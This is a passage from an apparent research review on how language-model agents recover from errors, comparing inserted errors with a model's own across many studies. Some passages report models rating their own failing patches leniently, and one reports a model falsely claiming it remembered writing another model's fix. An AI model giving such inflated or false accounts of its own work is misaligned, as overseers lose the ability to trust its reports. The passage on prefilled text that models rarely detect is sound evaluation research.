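Suppose the date bug is in either `invoice.py` or `timezone.py`, and the evidence so far gives `invoice.py` a 30 percent chance. In the demonstrations, experts edit the right file 95 percent of the time. If a model edits `invoice.py` on a guess and then treats the edit as an expert's, it raises that chance to 89 percent. Suppose also that the tests fail 20 percent of the time after an edit to the right file and always after an edit to the wrong one. When the tests fail, the model's estimate falls only to 62 percent. Without the mistaken update, it would have fallen from 30 to 8 percent, and the model would have had good reason to open `timezone.py`.

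Ortega and colleagues simulate a longer version with five slot machines. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The best machine pays out on 75 percent of plays and the others on 25 percent. If a model treats its own plays as the expert's, each play of a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3, so playing a machine and losing doubles the odds in its favour.

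In two of the three simulated runs of this kind, the model settled on a wrong machine. In the three runs where it treated its plays as interventions instead, it explored more and moved towards the best machine each time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the doubling follows directly from the numbers.

More demonstrations would not solve the problem, because none of them would include the hidden fact that the expert knew. In ordinary covariate shift, by contrast, the problem disappears if the learner can copy the expert exactly. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy similar to DAgger, in which an expert who knows the hidden fact provides the labels.

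*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language. For example, a model with too little information to identify a research paper's author guesses "Maxwell", then continues as though the guess were a fact. The paper proves that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the problem in the limit, for decision problems with finitely many states and actions. Agents that have gone through a lot of reinforcement learning should therefore have less of this problem, though the proof doesn't establish how much remains in any particular agent.

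A model of this kind would also treat an injected edit as evidence, since the edit appears in its own turn. How much the edit matters depends on the other evidence. If the code has already reduced the chance that the bug is in `invoice.py` to 1 percent, the same edit raises it only to 16 percent. Agents tend to guess when the evidence is thin, which is when the mistaken update does the most harm, whereas errors inserted at random will often land where the evidence is strong.

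### If the inputs are identical

A language model's probabilities for its next token depend on its weights and its input. If two inputs contain exactly the same tokens and the sampling settings are the same, the model has the same chance of producing each response, regardless of who wrote the tokens. A model keeps intermediate calculations from earlier in a run, but it can recompute them from the same tokens, apart from small rounding differences, so they are not a separate memory of having chosen an action.

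If the environment is also in the same state, the recovery rate must be the same whether the model made the error or it was injected. If an experiment shows a different response to the "same" error, something other than the error's source must therefore have changed.

Sometimes the change is visible in the model's input. Tsui places identical errors in either the user's turn or the model's turn, so the inputs differ only in the marker that introduces the turn.

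Hidden reasoning is harder to control. Many models reason privately before they answer or call a tool. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes a conversation in which the visible text carries over from one step to the next but the reasoning is discarded. In that case, an injected record could match a natural one completely. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how some Claude models can instead use reasoning from earlier turns if the developer sends it back unchanged. That reasoning is valid only with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages.

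Under rules that Anthropic applies to some accounts and models, changing an earlier message causes an error unless the developer drops the affected reasoning. If an experimenter inserts a wrong edit at turn 5 of a 20-turn run, the model may lose its private reasoning from every later turn, while in an unedited comparison run it keeps all of it. This loss could make recovery easier, because the reasoning might have contained a confident argument for `invoice.py`, or harder, because it might have contained a note that the edit was only a guess and that `timezone.py` was the next file to check.

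Removing the reasoning from both runs makes the comparison fairer, but the comparison then measures recovery by an agent that cannot reread its reasoning, which may not be the agent people use.

### Errors copied from another run or another model

An experimenter can save a whole run, including the mistake, then restore the environment and let the same model continue. This is still an own-error state, even though a person restarted the run, because both factors in the product come from that model. Sampling the mistakes at random also keeps their frequencies right, but sampling only from failed runs changes them.

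If a wrong step is moved into another run without its history, its probability there may be tiny, because the model produced it after different text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an inserted sentence on-policy only if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding text. In the paper's tests of whether inserted sentences changed a model's decisions, sentences from other runs of the same model had little effect, much like handwritten ones, while sentences sampled in context had larger effects. This suggests that fitting the context matters more than coming from the right model, though the inserted sentences weren't errors, so the result may not carry over to errors.

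An error taken from another model reflects that model's habits. It may still be a good substitute if both models share a weakness, for instance if a mention of printed dates in the bug report leads both to `invoice.py`. The other model's strength also matters. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models find errors in solutions to hard mathematics problems. In its tests, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. GPT-5 caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own, so a model's own errors are not always the hardest for it to detect.

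This makes rankings based on borrowed errors hard to interpret. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the original tasks Letta used but came third at continuing gpt-4o-mini's failed runs, where GPT-5 came first. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving a task from the start. The ranking does suggest that GPT-5 was better than Claude 4 Sonnet at recovering from gpt-4o-mini's errors. But the test included no errors made by either model, and whether GPT-5 was also better at recovering from its own depends on what errors it makes.

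## How models respond to their own text and to inserted text

A model would respond identically to identical inputs, so the source of a piece of text matters only if it changes the model's input. For example, an experimenter can inject a mistake that the agent often makes but word it in a way the agent seldom would. Some experiments vary who wrote the text, and others vary whose turn it appears in.

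### Entropy on a model's own text

Before each token, a language model gives a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how widely it spreads these probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 2.3 if ten are.

G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as how aeroplanes stay in the sky. They then put every answer in each model's own turn, as if that model had written it, and measured the model's average entropy as it read the answer. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers had simply been more predictable, all five should have had their lowest entropy on those.

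G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. In some of their comparisons, the texts differ in more than who wrote them. Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages without chat formatting, which also differ in subject and style. For the largest models, the gap between their own answers and other models' answers to the same questions was 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

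The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. It was also nearly absent in the base version of Llama, which had only been pretrained. In OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, the gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning widened it further. Results from small models may therefore not reliably predict how larger, heavily trained agents respond to inserted text.

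### The role of surprise

Part of the explanation is how surprising each token is. A token's surprise, S, is −log of the probability the model gave it just before reading it. When a model samples its own text, the average surprise equals the entropy, but inserted text can be much more surprising than that. G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying probability to a text and measured the model's entropy at the next position, H′. The results roughly followed a straight line:

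(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + b

The slope a was positive, so unexpected tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction. The constant b was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Changing the model's internal representation of surprise also changed the entropy of its predictions, which is good evidence that the representation affects entropy causally.

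Surprise depends on how likely the mistake was, whoever wrote it. In He and colleagues' household game, the untrained model was usually almost certain to make its original mistakes, so the median surprise of those mistakes was only 0.001 nats. An action with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9 nats, whether it was injected or the agent sampled it. So an injected error should stand out as surprising mainly when the agent would seldom have made it at that point.

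Text a model wrote can still be out of place when it is moved to the answer to another request. When asked to describe haggis, Llama begins "Haggis is". G. and Lindsey put those words at the start of its answer to a request to think of any food and explain why it was interesting. The model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same words followed the original request, and the same happened for all eight subjects they tried. A chat model has usually selected a topic before it writes its first word, and the inserted opening conflicts with that choice.

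Low entropy could make recovery harder. An agent that confidently continues after its own edit to `invoice.py` is unlikely to reopen the search, and the higher entropy that follows an inserted edit might make reopening it more likely. But entropy does not depend on which actions are likely. An agent that is 99 percent certain to undo the edit also has low entropy, while a confused agent with high entropy may spread its probability over several more wrong files. G. and Lindsey used questions that contained no mistakes to correct, and did not test agents, whose histories mix their own text with large amounts of tool output. A direct test would compare how likely an agent is to take a corrective action after its own errors and after matched injected ones.

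### Detection and reversion

A model may respond differently to inserted text without recognising that someone inserted it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured the response and the recognition separately. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option as the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier turn. After the model continued, they asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

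Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34 percent of the insertions in reasoning, 35 percent of those at the start of an answer and 9 percent of the inserted complete turns. It never flagged its own text as inserted. These rates depend heavily on the question the model is asked, and with the strongest prompting it detected 95 percent of the insertions in reasoning.

Opus 4.5 had written these passages itself when Wang and colleagues asked it to argue for a given option, so using the same model as author was not enough to make the text pass as natural. When they also gave it five of its ordinary answers to imitate, detection fell to 6 percent for reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds of insertion.

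Models often reverted to their usual preference without detecting the inserted text. Across models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and reversion was only 0.08. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, Opus 4.5 reverted without detecting it in 28 percent of cases. When it was the start of an answer, the more common mismatch was detecting the insertion but still going along with it, which also happened in 28 percent of cases.

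Rewriting the passages in another model's style raised the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect them 4.7-fold but had little effect on reversion. Reversion depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed the model's usual preference, which raised the odds of reversion about 32-fold.

An injection test could wrongly count this kind of reversion as recovery. An agent that nearly always chooses `timezone.py` may return to it soon after an inserted edit to `invoice.py`, because `timezone.py` is still its most likely choice. An agent that chose `invoice.py` itself has no such tendency to return to `timezone.py`. The first agent would get a high recovery rate even if it had no particular ability to notice mistakes.

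Wang and colleagues also collected runs by six models on 50 SWE-bench tasks and asked models whether the runs were their own. Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on its own runs and on other models' runs) of 80 and 77 percent with two wordings of the question. With two other wordings it scored 54 and 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Some of the answers had little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini said it remembered the whole thinking process behind a fix made by Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent might therefore disown a run that contains its own mistake just because the run failed.

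Formatting also affected attributions. The evaluation software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. Keeping the tags shifted its attributions by 24 percentage points on chat logs. On SWE-bench the shift was 8.5 points in the opposite direction, a difference of only four runs out of 47. The tags did not appear in the transcript viewer, so experimenters need to compare the raw inputs of their injected and natural runs.

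Models seldom mention an insertion unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues told 14 models only to continue conversations in which one turn had been replaced, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever commented on the replacement. So if a model doesn't mention an insertion, that is weak evidence that it responded as it would have to its own text.

### The same error in two roles

The simplest items in Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* are questions such as 1 + 1 with the answer 3. In one version, the wrong answer is in the model's turn and the model continues from there. In the other, it is part of the user's message and the model replies. A second set contains school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 wrote errors, and a third contains genuine errors from language models' solutions to harder problems. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

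1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

It is zero if the role makes no difference and 1 if the model never corrects errors in its own turn. Over 14 models without special training in reasoning, it averaged 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. The average accuracies were:

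| Where the error appears | Simple questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| User's turn | 91% | 88% | 62% |

The models could evidently correct many of the errors that they left alone in their own turn. But the tested model had not made the error in either version, so the experiment shows the effect of whose turn the error appears in, not of who made it. Tsui points out that the design also cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the error's position. After a complete answer in its own turn, the model's obvious next step is to stop, whereas a user's message calls for a reply. A coding agent's situation is different because it gets a tool's response to its edit and then starts a new turn.

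In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) removed part of this difference by always asking the model to check its reasoning. They inserted a wrong claim into an agent's thoughts and kept the tasks where the agent didn't correct it unprompted. In the comparison versions, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in a memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the agent explicitly corrected the claim significantly more often with at least one of these repetitions. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

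With Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the correction rate rose from 17 to 70 percent when the claim also appeared in the memory block. Repeating the claim inside the agent's thoughts added only 7 points, so drawing attention to it explains little of the increase. Putting the repeated claim in tags that suggested no role raised the rate to 40 percent. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text therefore seems to account for 23 points and the memory role for another 30, though each rate comes from only 30 tasks.

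These rates count only responses that identify the claim and reject it. Chen and colleagues found that models often worked out the correct answer without mentioning the mistake, and that there was no significant difference between roles when final answers were scored. The effect of role could therefore be much smaller if recovery doesn't require acknowledging the mistake. But in a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B normally solved, the model adopted a wrong claim in its final answer about 83 percent of the time when the claim was in its own thoughts, and at most 3.3 percent when it came from outside.

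### Natural errors and the selection problem

Tsui's test on models' own earlier errors included only errors the models had left uncorrected, so accuracy in the model's own turn was zero by construction. The models caught 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these errors when the errors appeared in the user's turn. This range is a lower bound on the share they could correct, but it does not measure the effect of role.

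Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and corrects 60 of them unprompted. A researcher moves the other 40 into the user's turn, and the model corrects 4. For those 40 mistakes, the correction rate is 0 percent in the model's own turn and 10 percent in the user's, so the model seems better at correcting mistakes in the user's turn. But if it would have corrected only 50 of the first 60 in the user's turn, the rates over all 100 mistakes are 60 percent in its own turn and 54 percent in the user's, which is the opposite result.

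Chance can also produce a gap. If a model has a 10 percent chance of correcting each mistake on any attempt, a second attempt at the uncorrected ones will fix about 10 percent of them, wherever they appear. A fair comparison would include the mistakes the model corrected. Researchers could also restart the model's own turn several times from just after each mistake and measure how often it recovers.

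Comparing errors that all appear in the user's turn is more informative about the source of the error. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 90 percent of the errors that GPT-4.1 had written into school mathematics solutions, but only 6 percent of its own uncorrected errors in another collection. Some problems in that collection were much harder, and without the two hardest sets the model corrected 12.5 percent. Part of the remaining gap must come from selecting errors the model had already failed to correct, and the model may also lack the knowledge to solve those problems. Even so, a high correction rate on someone else's errors is weak evidence that a model will correct its own.

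*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examined role and authorship together. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. When GPT-5 saw its patches in a user's turn in a fresh context, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one about 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when GPT-5 rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89 percent when it rated the patch in the same turn. The ratings of failing patches rose the most.

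Claude Sonnet 4 showed much less of this leniency when GPT-5's patches appeared in its own turn. This suggests that a model is most lenient toward text that is in its own turn and that it actually wrote, though the comparison also changes which model does the rating. Khullar and colleagues found that simply telling a model it had written a patch had little effect. The leniency also persisted in models that reasoned before rating.

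A fresh context may matter less for injected errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors inserted into code, documents and scripts. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent and single reviews with the full history scored 27.1 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was small and did not compare inserted errors with errors the model had made itself.

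### Explanations and reasoning models

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However", which often introduce a correction, are rare in ordinary fine-tuning data, where the median example contains none. In two collections of text generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such text reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. On school mathematics, its accuracy when its own turn contained an error rose from 2 to 36 percent. Almost none of the examples were mathematical, so the model probably learned a general habit of correction rather than more mathematics.

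Evidence also links the self-correction blind spot to how models represent roles internally. Tsui calculated the average difference in a model's activations between errors in its own turn and the same errors in the user's. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the user's side raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 2 to 31 percent, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work differently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation, but it assumes that the model generated the errors in its own turn, whereas Tsui inserted them.

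Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. When errors were inserted in its own turn, Qwen3-32B's average accuracy was 89 percent with extended reasoning and 4.5 percent without it. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, explicitly corrected every inserted error, wherever it appeared. The 64.5 percent average therefore should not be applied to current agents that reason before acting. Because the errors were inserted, these results do not show that reasoning models correct their own mistakes equally well.

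### Two opposed effects in an injection test

An error inserted into the agent's turn may look foreign and prompt a check, or simply conflict with what the agent would normally do. The agent may also continue from the error without checking it, because the error appears in its own turn. The first effect raises measured recovery and the second lowers it. Only the first separates injected errors from natural ones, since the agent's own mistakes also appear in its own turn.

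A hypothetical agent recovers from 30 percent of its own wrong edits to `invoice.py`, 45 percent of wrong edits that an experimenter inserts into its turn, and 80 percent when a user's message attributes the edit to a colleague. The 35-point difference between the two injected versions is the effect of role, which Tsui's experiment was designed to detect. The injection test overestimates the agent's recovery from its own wrong edits by 15 points. An experimenter could not calculate this error from the effect of role.

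Further training may also change the balance. Training on corrections can almost remove the effect of role, while reinforcement learning widened the entropy gap between OLMo-3's own text and other models' text. An agent trained in both ways might readily check its own turn and still respond differently to text it would not have written. This difference might not always help it recover, since unfamiliar text could also make its next actions less reliable.

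## How errors in the history lead to further errors

An error that an agent doesn't correct stays in its history and may affect every later step. The two-state model of recovery left out this effect, because an agent on track had the same chance of erring at every step. Suppose instead that an agent errs on 1 percent of steps until its first mistake and on 5 percent afterwards. Over 100 steps it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average, compared with one at a constant 1 percent. In the two-state model with a 5 percent chance of return per step, increasing the error rate from 1 to 5 percent raises the long-run share of steps off track from 17 to 50 percent.

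It is hard to tell from natural runs whether one error causes another. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps in easy tasks and 20 percent in hard ones, half the tasks are hard, and no error affects later steps. The agent's average error rate is 10.5 percent, but its rate on the step after an error is 19 percent, because most errors occur in hard tasks. To rule out this explanation, researchers keep the task the same and rewrite the history. Injected errors work well for this, although they may not have the same effect as the agent's own.

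### Errors in a running total

Sinha and colleagues used their running-total task again to separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of the mistakes in it. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, a drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from its length. Since the length is fixed at turn 100, any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors.

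With an error-free history, larger models did better at turn 100, and three models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the accuracy of these three fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. Larger models are better at finding likely continuations, so size doesn't remove the problem.

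Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than to produce likely text. The history also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary Gemma3 models that were asked to work step by step still made more mistakes after histories that contained errors. However, Sinha and colleagues had to generate the earlier reasoning with a program, which makes this test harder to interpret.

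The self-conditioning experiment, despite its name, used injected errors rather than the models' own. A separate test used Gemma3-12B's own answers. The model stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, but this limit shortened the history as well as removing old errors. A better estimate of the effect of a model's own errors would compare its accuracy at turn 100 of its own run with its accuracy after an error-free history of the same length.

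Sinha and colleagues also searched another group's annotations of failed agent runs for mistakes that seemed to result from earlier ones. They found such mistakes in roughly 48 percent of failures in the household game ALFWorld, 33 percent in an online shopping task and 20 percent in a test of general assistants. These were the agents' own errors, but the sample excludes runs that succeeded after a mistake, and some of the repeated mistakes may just reflect hard tasks.

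### Wrong drafts of the same solution

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a different kind of error, wrong draft solutions in the prompt, can badly affect reasoning models. They tested 11 models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems with nothing else in its context, and then again with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. The prompt told it to check each draft, give a verdict and then write a correct solution. The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each set, and Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that these models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

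Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B from 59 to 21 percent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91 to 85 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99 percent with or without the draft. Gemini's result is encouraging, but there were only 21 problems, and they were easy for it. The drafts also came from weaker models, so they may have contained mistakes that Gemini would rarely make.

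The puzzle set gives a clearer picture because it has 653 problems. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. The table gives the accuracy of six models, where "labelled" means that the prompt stated repeatedly that the draft's answer was wrong:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
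| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 57% | 57% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 42% | 39% | 74% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 57% | 52% | 74% |
| Nemotron-7B | 75% | 46% | 35% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 43% | 25% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 33% | 23% | 49% |

The label helped every model here, but none did as well as it had without a draft. Results varied on other sets. On ten competition problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 66 percent without a draft, 44 percent with an unlabelled draft and 25 percent with a labelled one. On general-knowledge questions, Nemotron-32B scored 67 percent without a draft and 80 percent with a labelled one. Those questions are multiple choice, so the label probably helped by ruling out an option.

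Cheng and colleagues also measured how closely new solutions resembled the drafts. A Game of 24 solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into another. For example, (7 + 5) × (3 + 1) wrongly makes 48, but changing the last plus to a minus gives a correct solution at a distance of one. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to it than solutions written without one, even when the prompt no longer allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft. This shows that the draft influenced the solution's structure. A solution close to a wrong draft can still be correct, as in the example, but the fall in accuracy shows that the influence was often harmful.

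Noticing the error did not always help either. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged a draft to be wrong, it still solved only 29 percent of the ten competition problems, compared with 52 percent without a draft. The Nemotron models often did at least as well after a correct verdict as they did without a draft. This comparison favours the models, because the drafts they correctly reject may belong to easier problems. In the training experiment by Wu and colleagues, models that caught their own errors also often went on to repeat them.

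One test in *Contextual Drag* used only the tested model's own work. GPT-OSS-20B received its previous solution as a draft, wrote a new one and repeated the process. Its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote over independent solutions became more accurate as the number of solutions grew. This test is closer to a model working from its own errors, but the drafts could be right or wrong, and Cheng and colleagues chose the model because wrong drafts had harmed its performance so much.

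### Repeated answers in a conversation

In *Contextual Drag*, the wrong solution was always part of the user's message. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) also put wrong answers in the model's own earlier turns. After each wrong answer, the user repeated the question without hinting that anything was wrong. In another version, the user suggested the wrong answer once. The paper tested three proprietary models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37 percent when the errors were in the model's turns and 39 percent when the user suggested the wrong answer. On coding problems, it fell by 36 and 45 percent, respectively.

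On controversial claims, models' own turns had more influence than the user's. Models reversed their usual position in 28 percent of responses after the opposite view appeared in their own turns, and in 18 percent after a user expressed it. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of role, because the models' turns repeated the answer several times and the user gave it only once.

Repeating a mistake in the history lowered accuracy further. Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, three small open-weight models lost between 10 and 42 percent of their accuracy after one mistake and between 24 and 62 percent after five. In a separate test, seven small models answered difficult science questions with four options. After five repetitions of an error, 65 to 94 percent of their wrong answers were that same error, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen evenly among the three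 wrong options.

For mathematics and code, the inserted answer was usually the tested model's own most common mistake. The content was therefore realistic, but the experimenters still chose to insert and repeat it. In the multiple-choice tests, they inserted a random wrong option. Nam and colleagues expect models' own mistakes to have a stronger effect, because a model is already likely to make them, but these experiments don't test that.

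In a smaller test, three open-weight models generated their own answers turn by turn, without feedback. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.8 percent after one attempt, 34.3 percent after two and 36.9 percent after three. This rise doesn't show that seeing its own mistakes helped the model, though it seems to contradict the main result. The test may have counted a question as solved once any attempt was right, which would mean scores could never fall, and every score did rise or stay level. If so, the model corrected about 8 percent of its failures on the second attempt, while picking another option at random would have corrected a third.

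An earlier answer can also affect a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed "Yes" or "No" in a model's turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked whether it is mainly a hobby. The two histories differed by only one token, which must therefore have caused any difference in the second answer. In all 22 open-weight models, removing one direction from the internal activations eliminated at least 83 percent of the effect. Armstrong tested these models without extended reasoning, and the first answer was not necessarily an error. Still, the result suggests how one wrong judgement could affect others. For example, an agent that concludes that the printing code changes dates may then misjudge related questions about `invoice.py`.

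### When reasoning helps

Sinha and colleagues found that thinking removed the effect of past errors, while Cheng and colleagues found that past errors had large effects even in models that think. Both tested Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference.

The running-total task and the task in *Contextual Drag* differ in ways that probably matter. In the running-total task, an earlier error is just a number, with no reasoning to support it. The words and their values are still in the context, so a model can ignore its past answers and add everything up again. In *Contextual Drag*, the error comes with a worked solution from a capable model. The model being tested must then solve the same hard problem, and it may have no reliable method of its own.

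GPT-OSS-120B scored 58 percent on a set of science questions without a draft in the prompt. With a wrong draft, it scored 36 percent when the prompt included an instruction to check the draft and 38 percent without the instruction, so the instruction is not the main reason for the drop.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests how a model responds to an injected error when it can solve the problem. The researchers took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. The model explicitly corrected the error in 27 percent of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45 percent. The error led to a wrong answer in the other 28 percent. The model had just answered all the questions correctly, so these figures probably overestimate how often it recovers from its own mistakes, some of which come from not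 knowing the answer.

If a coding agent wrongly edits `invoice.py`, explains why and then keeps looking for the same bug, its situation resembles the wrong-draft case. If it moves on to an unrelated request, its old explanation should matter less, as in the running-total example. Discarding earlier reasoning might also help, unless the agent repeated that reasoning in its visible messages.

### Removing the mistake from the history

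Deleting errors from the history might prevent further errors. Gumaan (2026) tested this idea in *Feedback That Backfires* with six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the models read a failed tool call followed by an error message. The average probability of making that call, out of four candidates, rose from 6 percent before the failure to 54 percent after it.

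Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the increase remained, and the presence of the call alone accounted for 83 percent of it. The models seem to have copied the call despite the error message. Replacing the call with a description of what had failed removed 76 percent of the increase.

A fixed procedure created these failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument. Gumaan chose this method so that every model would face the same errors, but as a result the models were unlikely to make those calls before reading them. By contrast, the untrained model in He and colleagues' household game was already almost certain to make its pivotal mistakes, so reading a mistake could hardly make the model more likely to repeat it.

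When Gumaan let the models act freely, deleting their failed calls before a retry made exact repetition 2.6 times as common and did not change how often they completed the task. Deletion restored the history that had produced the mistake, so the model tended to make it again. Artificial errors had the opposite effect, with repetition more likely when the failed call was in the history than when the history was clean. An experimenter who tested only artificial errors could easily recommend deleting failed calls, even though this makes models repeat their own errors more often.

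Deletion can also make the history disagree with the environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) takes 319 runs in which gemini-3.7-flash or gpt-5.6-luna had saved a wrong value and has other models continue them. In one version, the experimenters replace the wrong call and its confirmation with correct ones but leave the wrong value in place, and this hurts performance. Sinha and colleagues could correct their histories safely because their task was to keep a running total, with no files or database that could still hold the error. If someone removes the edit to `invoice.py` from an agent's record but not from the disk, the agent has less reason to look for it.

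### Whose errors each study used

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's own history with one written by researchers. It tested six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, with simulated calendar, task and email services. After an agent successfully completed a task, the service changed without warning. For example, a calendar renamed the field `attendees` to `guests`. The new tool definition listed `guests`, but agents often copied their earlier call. The calendar accepted it but saved an event with no participants.

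After such changes, agents with earlier experience succeeded in 49 percent of tasks, while agents without it succeeded in at least 88 percent. The harm mostly disappeared when the researchers wrote the history themselves and included a step that checked the interface or the result, because the agents copied the check too. A tidy, hand-written history can therefore make an agent look more careful than it is. The experiment did not test the effects of an agent's own errors, because the agents' earlier calls had been correct when they made them.

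The studies of errors differ in who made the mistakes:

| Study and test | What the history contains | Who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, running total | Wrong totals at a chosen rate | The experimenters |
| Cheng and colleagues, main test | One or two wrong solutions | Three open-weight models, sometimes including the tested one |
| Cheng and colleagues, repeated refinement | The previous solution, right or wrong | The tested model |
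| Nam and colleagues, shapes and code | A common wrong answer, often repeated | Usually the tested model, but the experimenters inserted it |
| Nam and colleagues, multiple choice | A random wrong option | The experimenters |
| Nam and colleagues, successive attempts | Earlier answers, right or wrong | The tested model |
| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | One altered step in correct reasoning | The experimenters |
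| Gumaan, failed calls | An altered version of a correct call | A fixed procedure |
| Gumaan, free runs | Failed calls | The tested model |
| *Cleaning an Agent's History* | A wrong value saved in the environment | Two other models |

The tests with artificial errors give the best evidence that errors in a history can cause more errors, because the experimenters changed the history and kept the task the same. They don't measure the effect of an agent's own errors, which could be larger, since whatever caused the first mistake may still be there, or smaller, if the agent was going to repeat the mistake anyway. The results for recent frontier models are also limited. The newest model tested by Cheng and colleagues or by Nam and colleagues is Claude Sonnet 4.6.

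Natural runs contain agents' own errors, but it is hard to tell whether those errors caused a failure or the task was just difficult. In 727 runs with errors, Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18 percent when they recovered from only some, and 21 percent when they recovered from none. Fixing one mistake may therefore help little if another still blocks the task. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that looked ahead at the consequences recovered much more often.

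Duan and colleagues also found that recovering from one error was associated with recovering from later errors of the same type. The agent may be reusing the earlier correction, which is still in its history, or it may already be good at fixing that type of error.

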